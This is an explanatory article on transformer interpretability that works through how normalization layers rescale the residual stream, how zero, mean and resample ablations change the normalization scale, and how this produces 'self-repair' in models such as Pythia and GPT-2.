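# How normalization layers couple the components of a transformer

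## The residual stream, normalization and ablation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, adds the outputs of many parts into a running sum and divides that sum by its own size before turning it into a prediction. If a researcher removes a part followed only by this division, such as an attention head at the end of certain models, the prediction still changes by less than the part had contributed.

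Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this in Pythia-1B, an openly released model with about one billion parameters. They had expected later layers to account for nearly all such compensation, but no layers came after these heads. The remaining explanation was the normalization layer, which performs the division and which interpretability researchers often treated as a technicality.

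### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit before comparing runs.

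Between the text and the logits the model maintains one vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream*. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block holds an attention layer, whose heads carry information from one position to another, and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron), a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. None of these parts overwrites the stream; each computes a vector and adds it. At any depth, then, the stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added:

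$$r = \sum_i c_i$$

Each $c_i$ is the output of one *component*, which can be an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or the embedding. The usual code for an attention layer stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which hides each head's separate contribution. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one piece per head and showed that the product equals the sum of the separate head outputs. Pythia-160M, for example, has 12 blocks of 12 heads and a stream of 768 numbers per position. Its final stream is the sum of 157 vectors (from 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the embedding), plus some constant bias terms.

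The last step is the *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. The model normalizes the final stream and takes its dot product with each row:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(r)$$

Without the normalization, each logit would be a sum with one term per component, and deleting a component from the final stream would subtract exactly its term.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

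Two normalization layers are in common use. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{S}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j x_j,\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

and RMSNorm computes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{S}\odot\gamma,\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2+\epsilon}$$

The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor $S$, called the *normalization scale*, is the standard deviation of the entries in LayerNorm and their root mean square in RMSNorm. For the vector (1, 3, 5, 7), LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4 and divides by about 2.24, while RMSNorm divides by about 4.58 without subtracting the mean.

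Both layers compute $S$ from the vector at a single position, so every position in every text has its own scale. All the components that make up the vector share that scale.

Researchers introduced normalization layers to improve training. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) observed that a change in one layer's output tends to cause highly correlated changes in the next layer's inputs. Fixing the mean and variance of those inputs stabilized their recurrent networks and shortened training. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) argued that the benefit came from rescaling and that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Their models performed about as well with RMSNorm as with LayerNorm, and running time fell by 7% to 64%.

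Batch normalization, an older method, computes the mean and variance over a batch of training examples instead of over the entries of one vector. After training, it uses fixed estimates of both, so it only multiplies and shifts by constants. Layer normalization continues to compute them from each input. Ba and colleagues presented it as an advantage that the layer performs the same computation in training and in use, and that it doesn't depend on the size of the batch or the length of the text. But this also makes the finished model harder to analyze in parts, because the divisor changes with the input.

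Most of LayerNorm is nevertheless harmless. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, since it only removes the part of $x$ that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Multiplying by $\gamma$ is linear too, and adding $\beta$ is a constant shift. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, the pieces combine:

$$W\,\text{LN}(x)+b=\frac1S\Big[W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\big)\Big]x+(W\beta+b)$$

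Here $\text{diag}(\gamma)$ is the matrix with the gain on its diagonal and $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The square bracket and the last term contain only learned weights, so a researcher can calculate them once and store them as the next layer's new weight matrix and bias. Interpretability researchers call this *folding*. It doesn't change the model's outputs, and it leaves division by $S$ as the normalization layer's only operation.

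The division by $S$ cannot be folded into the weights because it is not linear. Apart from a small effect of $\epsilon$, doubling every entry of $x$ also doubles $S$ and leaves the output unchanged, whereas a linear map would double its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the remaining factor $1/S$ as a variable reweighting of all the paths through the layer, and they suggested training future models with batch normalization to avoid this problem. More commonly, researchers *freeze the scale* by recording $S$ in an ordinary run and holding it at that value, which makes the whole layer linear for that one input.

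The mean subtraction can also move into the layers that write to the stream. If every component's output has a mean of zero, so does the sum, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result on a vector with zero mean. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) used this fact to convert one common transformer design from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, extended the conversion to other networks and gained 2% to 12% in speed without changing any prediction. The choice between the two layers matters little for the coupling between components, because both divide by a shared $S$.

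### Where the normalization layers sit

In GPT-2 and Llama, each sublayer (an attention or MLP layer) takes a normalized copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream unnormalized. This arrangement is called *pre-norm*. Nothing rescales the stream itself between sublayers, so its size typically grows with depth (*GeoNorm*, 2026). One more normalization layer, the *final normalization*, therefore follows the last block, directly before the unembedding. The normalization layers at the sublayer inputs are called the *internal normalization*. A pre-norm model with 12 blocks has 24 of these layers and one final normalization layer.

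Writing $N$ for a normalization layer, $x$ for the stream that enters a block and $x'$ for the stream that leaves it, the main designs look like this:

| Models | What one block computes |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, Llama | $h = x + \text{Attn}(N(x))$, then $x' = h + \text{MLP}(N(h))$ |
| Pythia | $x' = x + \text{Attn}(N(x)) + \text{MLP}(N(x))$ |
| Gemma 2 | $h = x + N(\text{Attn}(N(x)))$, then $x' = h + N(\text{MLP}(N(h)))$ |
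| OLMo 2 | $h = x + N(\text{Attn}(x))$, then $x' = h + N(\text{MLP}(h))$ |

Pythia is also a pre-norm model, but its attention and MLP layers work in parallel. Within each block, both take the same stream as input, and neither receives the other's output. In GPT-2, a head in the last block is still followed by an MLP layer, whose output could change when the head is removed. In Pythia, the output of a last-block head goes straight to the final normalization and the unembedding, so a later MLP layer can't explain the opening puzzle.

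Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of every sublayer, a design that *Peri-LN* (2025) named and studied. OLMo 2 normalizes only the outputs, and also normalizes the queries and keys from which attention computes its weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that these two changes together made training more stable than the standard placement. The original transformer of 2017 instead normalized the stream itself after each addition, a difference that *LayerRoPE* (2026) points out. *Peri-LN* compared normalizing both sides with normalizing only the outputs and found similar loss and stability, with a slight edge for both sides in models of 400 million and one billion parameters. OLMo 3 keeps OLMo 2's placement, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

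Output normalization makes what a head adds to the residual stream depend on the other heads in its layer. An OLMo attention layer sums the outputs of its heads and divides that sum by its scale before adding the result to the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) shows how large the error can be when this step is ignored. A reconstruction from individual heads, which should have come to 1, came to 3.05 without the output normalization and to 0.9999 with the gain and the scale included. The same check on Llama 3.1, which has no output normalization, gave 1.0008 without any correction.

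### Ablation

To find out how much a component matters, researchers replace its output in the middle of a run, let the rest of the model continue, and compare the logits with those of the ordinary run. This is *ablation*, and it has three common forms:

- **Zero ablation** puts a vector of zeros in place of the component's output.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average output over many texts, which removes whatever was specific to the current text and keeps the constant part.
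- **Resample ablation** puts in the output that the same component produced on an unrelated text.

Forms of ablation differ in how strange a state they create. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can produce a combination of internal values that no real input would produce, which makes the model's behaviour hard to interpret. They consider zero ablation the worst in this respect, because it disturbs the size of the stream, and therefore $S$, the most. Resample ablation at least substitutes a vector that the component actually produces. This vector usually has little to do with the correct next token, so its contribution to that token's logit is close to zero.

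### Two quantities with one name

Ablation measures the total effect of removing a component, including how later layers respond. Researchers also want to measure the *direct effect*, the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later attention or MLP layer. The literature has two definitions of the direct effect, which differ in how they treat the final normalization.

In a pre-norm model, we can fold every part of the final normalization except the division into the unembedding. Let $w$ be the folded row for the correct next token, $r$ the final residual stream, $S$ its scale and $c$ the output of one component. The correct token's logit is then $w\cdot r/S$ plus a constant bias.

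Rushing and Nanda define the direct effect of the component as its own term in this sum, with $S$ at its ordinary value:

$$\text{fixed-scale direct effect}(c)=\frac{w\cdot c}{S}$$

These terms have the convenient property that they add up to the logit, again apart from biases. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, call the same quantity *direct logit attribution* and treat it as an approximation. What they call the direct effect is the change in the logit when they subtract $c$ from the final stream and normalize what is left from scratch. With $S_{-c}$ for the scale of the remaining vector $r-c$, that is

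$$\text{recomputed direct effect}(c)=\frac{w\cdot r}{S}-\frac{w\cdot (r-c)}{S_{-c}}$$

The two papers disagree about what counts as a direct effect. Baroni and colleagues follow causal inference, where a direct effect is one that passes through no intermediate component, and they include the response of the final normalization in it. Rushing and Nanda treat that response separately, as one of the things that can compensate for the loss of a head. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who applies one paper's definition to a number from the other will misread it, so the two quantities need the separate names given in the formulas.

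For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, a head's direct effect is 1 with the scale held fixed, and removing the head's output reduces the scale by 2%. The remaining contributions add up to 9 under the old scale and 9/0.98, or about 9.18, under the new one. The recomputed direct effect is therefore 10 − 9.18, or about 0.82.

If the head is in the last block of a Pythia model, 0.82 is also the entire loss under zero ablation, since no later layer can change it. Rushing and Nanda call the missing 0.18 *self-repair*, the part of a component's fixed-scale direct effect that does not appear as a loss at the output. For heads in earlier blocks, the same subtraction combines the response of the final normalization with the responses of all the layers in between. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the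 self-repair is 0.3.

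## How removing one component rescales all the others

Rushing and Nanda calculate how much the correct token's logit changes in the simplest case, removing a head in the last block of a Pythia model, where only the final normalization can respond.

### The two-term equation

In the notation introduced above, and leaving out the constant bias, which cancels in the difference between two runs, the ordinary logit is

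$$\text{logit}=\frac{w\cdot r}{S}$$

The ablation puts a vector $c'$ in place of the head's output $c$. The stream becomes $r'=r+(c'-c)$, and the normalization layer calculates a new scale $S'$ from it:

$$\text{logit}'=\frac{w\cdot r'}{S'}=\frac{w\cdot r}{S'}+\frac{w\cdot(c'-c)}{S'}$$

Multiplying and dividing both fractions by $S$ expresses them in quantities from the ordinary run:

$$\text{logit}'=\frac{S}{S'}\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},\qquad \Delta\text{DE}=\frac{w\cdot c'}{S}-\frac{w\cdot c}{S}$$

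Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's fixed-scale direct effect. Under zero ablation it is simply minus the original direct effect, and under resample ablation it is usually close to that. Subtracting the ordinary logit from both sides gives

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the scale stays the same, $S/S'$ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly $\Delta\text{DE}$, as expected when no layer follows the head. Otherwise, $(S/S'-1)\times\text{logit}$ is also added. This term rescales the whole original logit, most of which came from components that the researcher did not touch. Its size depends on how far the ablation moved $S$, not on how much the head contributed to this particular token.

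The other term, $(S/S')\times\Delta\text{DE}$, is the expected loss multiplied by the same ratio. Rushing and Nanda point out that this second rescaling matters less, because a head's direct effect is usually much smaller than the full logit. With a scale ratio of 1.02, a logit of 10 gains 0.2, while a loss of 0.5 grows by only 0.01.

Self-repair is the difference between $\Delta\text{logit}$ and $\Delta\text{DE}$, so in this simple case

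$$\text{self-repair}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\left(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

The last bracket is the logit after the ablation, computed with the old scale. This logit was 9 in the earlier example. The sign of the repair depends on the token as well as on the scale. Logits here are measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, so a token below the average has a negative logit, and a falling scale makes it more negative.

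The equation also shows that ablating a component can raise the correct logit even if the component was helping it. Under zero ablation, this happens whenever the component's share of the logit is smaller than the fraction by which the scale $S$ falls. If a head supplies 3% of the logit and removing it lowers $S$ by 5%, the new logit is 0.97/0.95 of the old one, an increase of about 2%. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases under zero ablation in Pythia-160M.

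### When an ablation shrinks the stream

The remaining components grow if $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and shrink if it is larger. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) points out that dividing by $S$ gives the vector a length of $\sqrt d$. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, $S$ is therefore the length of the stream divided by $\sqrt d$. If $|r|$ and $|r'|$ are the lengths of the stream before and after the removal, with the mean already subtracted in the case of LayerNorm, the scale ratio is $|r|/|r'|$.

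For zero ablation the new length follows from the law of cosines:

$$|r-c|^2=|r|^2-2\,|r|\,|c|\cos\theta+|c|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $c$ and $r$. The stream gets shorter only if the middle term outweighs the last one, which means

$$\cos\theta>\frac{|c|}{2\,|r|}$$

Suppose the stream has length 100, the component has length 20, the correct logit is 10 and the component's direct effect is 0.5. Removing the component then shortens the stream only if the cosine between them is above 0.1. With a cosine of 0.2, the squared length falls from 10,000 to 9,600, and the remaining components are scaled up by a factor of 1.021. This rescaling adds 0.21 to the original logit and raises the loss from removing the component to 0.51, so the logit falls by about 0.30 instead of 0.5. With a cosine of 0, the squared length rises to 10,400, the remaining components are scaled down by a factor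 of 0.981, and the logit falls by about 0.68. A component with the same direct effect can therefore appear less than half as important at one cosine as at another.

Resample ablation removes one vector and adds another. Assume that the replacement also has length 20, is orthogonal to the rest of the stream (at a right angle to $r-c$), and contributes nothing to the correct token. It adds 400 to the squared length that zero ablation would leave:

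| Cosine of $c$ with $r$ | Zero ablation: scale ratio | Zero ablation: change in logit | Resample ablation: scale ratio | Resample ablation: change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 | −0.68 | 0.962 | −0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | −0.50 | 0.981 | −0.68 |
| 0.2 | 1.021 | −0.30 | 1.000 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.043 | −0.10 | 1.021 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 1.066 | +0.13 | 1.043 | −0.10 |

At a cosine of 0.2, the replacement restores exactly the length that the removal took away, so $S$ does not change and the logit falls by the full 0.5. Resampling changes the scale less than zeroing does at cosines of 0.2 and above, but not at every lower cosine. If the component's cosine with the stream is 0, removing it lengthens the stream, and the replacement lengthens it further.

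In this example, a cosine of 0.2 means the component is at a right angle to the rest of the stream. Because the component is itself part of $r$, its cosine with the total is then $|c|/|r|$ = 20/100, not zero. Zero ablation therefore shrinks the stream whenever the component is unrelated to the others, and lengthens it only if the component was cancelling part of them. Under resample ablation with a replacement of equal size, an unrelated component leaves $S$ unchanged, and $S$ falls only if the component pointed partly in the same direction as the rest.

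Rushing and Nanda expect such agreement because components often write correlated outputs, and a replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to point in the same direction as the residual stream. The agreement should be stronger on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, since other components are probably predicting the same token there. The ratios they measured for one head in Pythia-160M were above 1 on most of these tokens.

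Independent evidence from whole layers suggests that outputs line up with the stream. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, found that the stream in GPT-2 XL grows much faster than it would if layer outputs were uncorrelated. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine between each sublayer's output and the stream it joins in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten mathematics problems. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, mostly negative until the middle of the network, and positive after that. Outputs therefore tend to lengthen the stream in the late layers, where researchers most often look for direct effects. But these are averages over attention and MLP layers, and a single head can point the other way.

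### What the final normalization cannot do

A normalization layer computes a separate scale for each position, so it cannot link components at different positions. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) expresses this as a block-diagonal derivative, with one block for each of the text's $n$ tokens and zeros in every entry that would connect two positions. Researchers usually ablate a head at all positions at once, which changes each position's scale by its own amount. A change at one position can still affect another, but only through a later attention layer.

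At the final normalization, the ratio $S/S'$ multiplies the logit of every token in the vocabulary at a given position. This has the same effect as changing the sampling temperature, which divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. Here $T=S'/S$, so a smaller scale makes the model more confident and a larger one makes it less confident. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, that token is about 20.1 times as probable. With $S/S'=1.02$, the difference becomes 3.06 and the token is about 21.3 times as probable.

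Multiplying all logits by one positive number leaves their order unchanged. In models with LayerNorm, however, two tokens with nearly equal logits could in principle swap places, because the folded bias $\beta$ adds a fixed amount to each logit that the ratio does not multiply. RMSNorm, as defined above, has no such bias. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that use this rescaling to change the model's confidence while rarely changing its top prediction.

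A head's removal can of course change the ranking through $\Delta\text{DE}$, which differs from token to token. But if the removal makes a wrong token overtake the right one at a fixed scale, recalculating the scale can't reverse that. Rushing and Nanda give the amount by which normalization repairs token $a$ relative to token $b$, due to the rescaling of the existing logits, as

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)(\text{logit}_a-\text{logit}_b)$$

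With a ratio of 1.02 and a gap of 10 logits, this is 0.2, which they consider a nontrivial fraction of a head's direct effect, since direct effects above 1 already count as significant. The formula also implies that the correct token's logit can recover slightly while its odds against a wrong token get worse. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 8 and a wrong one has 10. The same ratio raises the correct logit to 8.16, which counts as self-repair, but it also raises the wrong one to 10.2, so the gap widens from 2 to 2.04.

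### What internal normalizations pass on

The internal normalizations don't have this uniform effect, because each one's output feeds into a nonlinear layer. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −2.02 and uses ReLU, a function that turns negative inputs into zero. If the normalized stream contributes 2.00 to its input, the neuron is off. A scale ratio of 1.021 raises that contribution to 2.04 but doesn't change the bias, so the neuron switches on. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function, but their biases also stay fixed. The change in a neuron's output can affect some logits more than others, which can change their order.

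Attention responds differently. A head scores each position it can read from by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the position being scored, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Apart from biases, each score contains one factor of $1/S$ from the current position and another from the position being scored. Changing the scale at the current position multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which sharpens or flattens the attention pattern. Changing it at one of the other positions multiplies only that position's score, which can change how it ranks against the others.

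Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, examined this problem without any ablation. They write a stream vector as a sum of parts, for example one for the token's position, one for its type and one for the type of the previous token. A head that needs only the position can select it with a linear projection, but it receives

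$$\frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{|x_{\text{pos}}+x_{\text{type}}+x_{\text{prev-type}}|}$$

and the unwanted parts still affect the result through the length of the sum. In models trained to add numbers, Menary and colleagues disturbed the lengths artificially by up to 10%. In about 1% of cases a head's attention jumped to a different token, which they call circuit collapse.

They concede that specific examples of such interference are hard to find, since a fully trained model should have learned to manage it on familiar inputs. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) supports this expectation with evidence from seven models, in which the length of the stream at a given layer varied little from input to input. Ordinary text should therefore cause little interference. An ablation may cause more, because the model had no chance to adapt to the missing component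 during training.

Removing a component also changes the scale computed by later normalization layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, so the output of a head in the first block affects the scale at 23 normalizations inside the blocks and at the final one. Baroni and colleagues conclude that each component affects almost every component downstream of it through the scale, including components that don't otherwise use its output.

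### The derivative of normalization

For small changes, calculus gives a simpler description of the coupling. Consider the division step alone, $N(x)=x/S$, and add a small vector $\delta$ to $x$. The numerator changes by $\delta$. The scale changes too, by $x\cdot\delta/(dS)$, and only the part of $\delta$ along $x$ contributes to that dot product. Combining the two changes with the quotient rule, and using $|x|^2=dS^2$, gives

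$$N(x+\delta)-N(x)\approx\frac1S\left(\delta-\frac{x\cdot\delta}{|x|^2}\,x\right)$$

or, as a matrix of derivatives,

$$J=\frac1S\left(I-\frac{xx^{\top}}{|x|^2}\right)$$

The subtracted term is the part of $\delta$ parallel to $x$, so a small change in that direction has no effect on the output. A small change perpendicular to $x$ reaches the output divided by $S$. For LayerNorm, the same formula applies to the vector after its mean is subtracted, and changes to the mean also have no effect. The 2020 paper *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* derived this matrix for transformers.

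Because of the constant $\epsilon$, the projection does not remove the parallel part completely. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives the fraction that survives as $\epsilon/(\sigma^2 + \epsilon)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. This fraction is negligible unless the stream is almost zero.

The parallel direction is only one of hundreds or thousands. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied how many independent directions gradients keep as they pass through an untrained network, and found that the projection in the normalization layers accounts for a negligible part of the loss of directions. The parallel direction matters more in attribution, because the stream points along it and some components' outputs do so in part. In the extreme case where a component's output is exactly $0.2\,r$, its fixed-scale direct effect is a fifth of every logit, or 2 on a logit of 10.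 Removing it shortens the stream by 20%, which lowers $S$ by 20% and leaves every logit unchanged.

Applied to the zero ablation of a small component with direct effect $\text{DE}$, the derivative gives

$$\Delta\text{logit}\approx-\text{DE}+\frac{|c|}{|r|}\cos\theta\times\text{logit}$$

This approximation predicts some repair at any positive cosine. It has no threshold of $|c|/(2|r|)$ because that threshold comes from the squared term $|c|^2$, which the derivative omits. For the component of length 20 and cosine 0.2, it predicts a fall of 0.10 where the true value is 0.30, so a linear estimate can be very inaccurate for a component of that size. For a component of length 2, the approximate and exact scale ratios are 1.0040 and 1.0038.

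### How growth with depth changes the balance

All these formulas include the size of a component relative to the stream, and in most pre-norm models the stream gets longer from block to block. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, explain why adding writes tends to lengthen the stream. A write that points along the stream lengthens it, and so does a write at a right angle to it, by Pythagoras. Only writes that consistently oppose the stream would keep it short. If the writes are orthogonal and equal in size, the stream's length grows with the square root of their number, so after a hundred writes each one is a tenth as long as the total, whereas each would be a hundredth as long if they all pointed the same way.

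Heimersheim and Turner measured the growth in a range of trained models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A write that makes up 10% of the stream's length at layer 5 makes up about 2% at layer 41 if no later layer adds to it or erases it. Its direct contribution to any logit shrinks in the same proportion, because the final normalization divides by the larger scale. Its influence on the scale can shrink even faster. If the write is orthogonal to everything else in the stream, deleting it shortens the stream by about 0.5% at layer 5 and by about 0.02% at layer 41.

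Heimersheim and Turner suspect that models use this dilution to get rid of old information. To erase a vector $v$ from the stream, a layer would have to write $-v$, but it receives $v/S$, from which the length of $v$ is hard to recover. It is easier to write new information as a longer vector than the old. They found some support for a learned mechanism in the weights of GPT-2 XL. The matrices through which attention heads write grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and MLP layers 30 to 43 produced growing outputs even from random inputs of constant size. However, they call the purpose a guess, and the growth has exceptions. In some of EleutherAI's models the stream became shorter in places, and the first token of a text followed a different curve.

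In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues also found that the stream grew rapidly, but the sublayers' outputs grew more slowly. The ratio of each sublayer's output to the stream was fairly constant in the first half of the network and much lower in the second, then rose again in the last few layers. They suggest weight decay as a cause of the slower growth, because it penalizes large weights, and a layer with normalized input needs larger weights to produce a longer output.

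A write of a given size also turns the stream less as the stream grows. An orthogonal vector of length 20 turns a stream of length 40 by about 27 degrees, but turns a stream of length 400 by only about 3. Figliolia and Millidge note that a pre-norm layer cannot adjust for this token by token, because the normalization at its input removes the stream's length. The layer therefore produces the same output for two streams with the same direction but different lengths, and that output is larger relative to the shorter stream.

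Designers have tried several ways to limit the growth. *LayerRoPE* describes LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of block $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$. It also describes methods that multiply each layer's output by a learned factor that starts near zero. Figliolia and Millidge instead remove the part of each output that is parallel to the stream before adding it, because this part changes the stream's length but not its direction. They keep the length as a separate number that acts as the temperature of the final prediction.

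In an ordinary pre-norm model, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so deleting a head changes the scale by different amounts at different normalization layers. A head in an early block writes into the stream while its norm is still small, so deleting the head can noticeably change the scale at the next few normalization layers, but its direct contribution to the final scale is small. Deleting it can still change the final scale indirectly if the layers in between change their outputs in response.

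## Self-repair caused by the final normalization

Before Rushing and Nanda's work, two studies had found that a model can compensate for a missing component. They traced the compensation to later attention heads and MLP layers, but neither measured how much of it came from normalization.

### The discovery of self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the model gave it a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Three attention heads, which the researchers call name movers, attend to the name that appears only once and copy it to the output. Ablating all three together reduced the difference between the two names' logits by only 5%, although the researchers had expected it to break this behaviour.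 Other heads had begun to copy the name instead. The researchers selected the eight with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers.

They guessed that dropout caused the self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours models that still work when parts are missing.

The experiment did not freeze the normalization scales, so the model recalculated all of them after the ablation. A scale ratio above 1 also increases the difference between two logits, so normalization could have supplied some of the repair. Normalization was probably not the main cause, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small keep about 81% of their growth when the scales are frozen.

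In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's most likely next token.

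McGrath et al. (2023) expected that ablating a layer would lower the logit of the most likely token by at least the layer's direct effect, since the ablation could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the most likely token's logit, and that lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

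This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

Their method could not identify normalization as a separate source of repair. They calculated total compensation by summing the changes in the direct effects of all later attention and MLP layers, with no term for a change in the normalization scale. They also held the scale of the final normalization fixed when calculating direct effects, to make each layer's contribution linear.

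### Testing single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when only one head is removed. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models and Llama-7B on text from The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. They ran the Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on one million tokens, and the other models on fewer.

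For each head, they recorded the correct next token's logit and the head's fixed-scale direct effect on it, before and after resample-ablating the head. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect.

This difference is negative when the model compensates for losing a head that pushes the correct token down, because that head's direct effect is negative. It is also negative when ablating a head with a positive direct effect lowers the logit by more than that effect. In that case the ablation has damaged later computations, and Rushing and Nanda do not count this as self-repair.

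The effect of normalization is still visible after subtracting each run's average logit, because the scale ratio multiplies the logits and so changes the differences between them.

Most heads have little direct effect on most tokens, so Rushing and Nanda ranked the tokens separately for each head and kept the 2% on which its direct effect was largest, or 20,000 tokens out of a million. Averages over these tokens describe self-repair of the head's main role and give little information about the other 98%.

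On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so the logit still fell somewhat, and its size varied widely from token to token. In Pythia-410M, two heads that showed self-repair on average showed almost none on some tokens, while on others the logit rose after the ablation. Another head in that model had a substantial direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the loss from ablating the head. McGrath and colleagues had seen similarly weak relations for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that this was because removing a whole layer was too drastic a change, but the scatter remained when they removed single heads.

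### Heads with nothing after them but normalization

For most heads in a network, the repair could come from later heads, later MLP layers or normalization. For a head in the last block of a Pythia model, it can come only from the final normalization, because the block's attention and MLP layers run in parallel.

*Pythia* (2023) gives training efficiency as the reason for running the two layers in parallel, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) cites a 15% increase in throughput from the same design in an earlier system.

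For heads in earlier blocks, Rushing and Nanda describe a comparison that separates the effect of normalization from other sources of self-repair. They ablate a head and hold the outputs of all later components at their ordinary values. Nothing can compensate for the ablation if they also freeze the final scale, but if they let the model recalculate the scale, it recovers a significant part of the lost logit.

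### Scale ratios under different ablations

To measure the response of the scale directly, they chose head L11H2 of Pythia-160M. The name means head 2 in layer 11, which is the last of the model's 12 layers because the count starts at zero. On the head's top 2% of tokens, they compared the scale before and after each form of ablation:

| Ablation | Share of tokens with a scale ratio above 1 |
|---|---|
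| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

On nearly all of these tokens, removing the head shortened the stream and amplified what remained. The percentages measure how often this happened, not how strong the amplification was. Rushing and Nanda picked L11H2 because it demonstrates the effect well, so other heads may show it less consistently.

Their explanation is the agreement between components described earlier, which a replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to restore.

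The order of the three ablations also makes sense algebraically. Let $m$ be the head's average output and $c'$ a replacement drawn at random from the same outputs. Averaging the squared length of the stream over all the possible replacements gives

$$\overline{|r-c+c'|^2}=|r-c+m|^2+\overline{|c'-m|^2}$$

The first term on the right is the squared length under mean ablation, and the second is the variance of the head's output. Resample ablation therefore leaves a longer stream, on average, than mean ablation. Zero ablation also removes the average output $m$, which shortens the stream further unless $m$ points against the rest of the stream.

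In the earlier example, the stream has length 100, the head's output has length 20 and a cosine of 0.3 with the stream, the correct token's logit is 10, and the head's direct effect on it is 0.5. We also assume that the head's average output has length 12, and that the average and resampled outputs are both orthogonal to the rest of the stream and contribute nothing to the correct token's logit.

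| Ablation | Squared length of the stream | Scale ratio | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9,200 | 1.043 | −0.10 |
| Mean | 9,344 | 1.035 | −0.17 |
| Resample | 9,600 | 1.021 | −0.30 |

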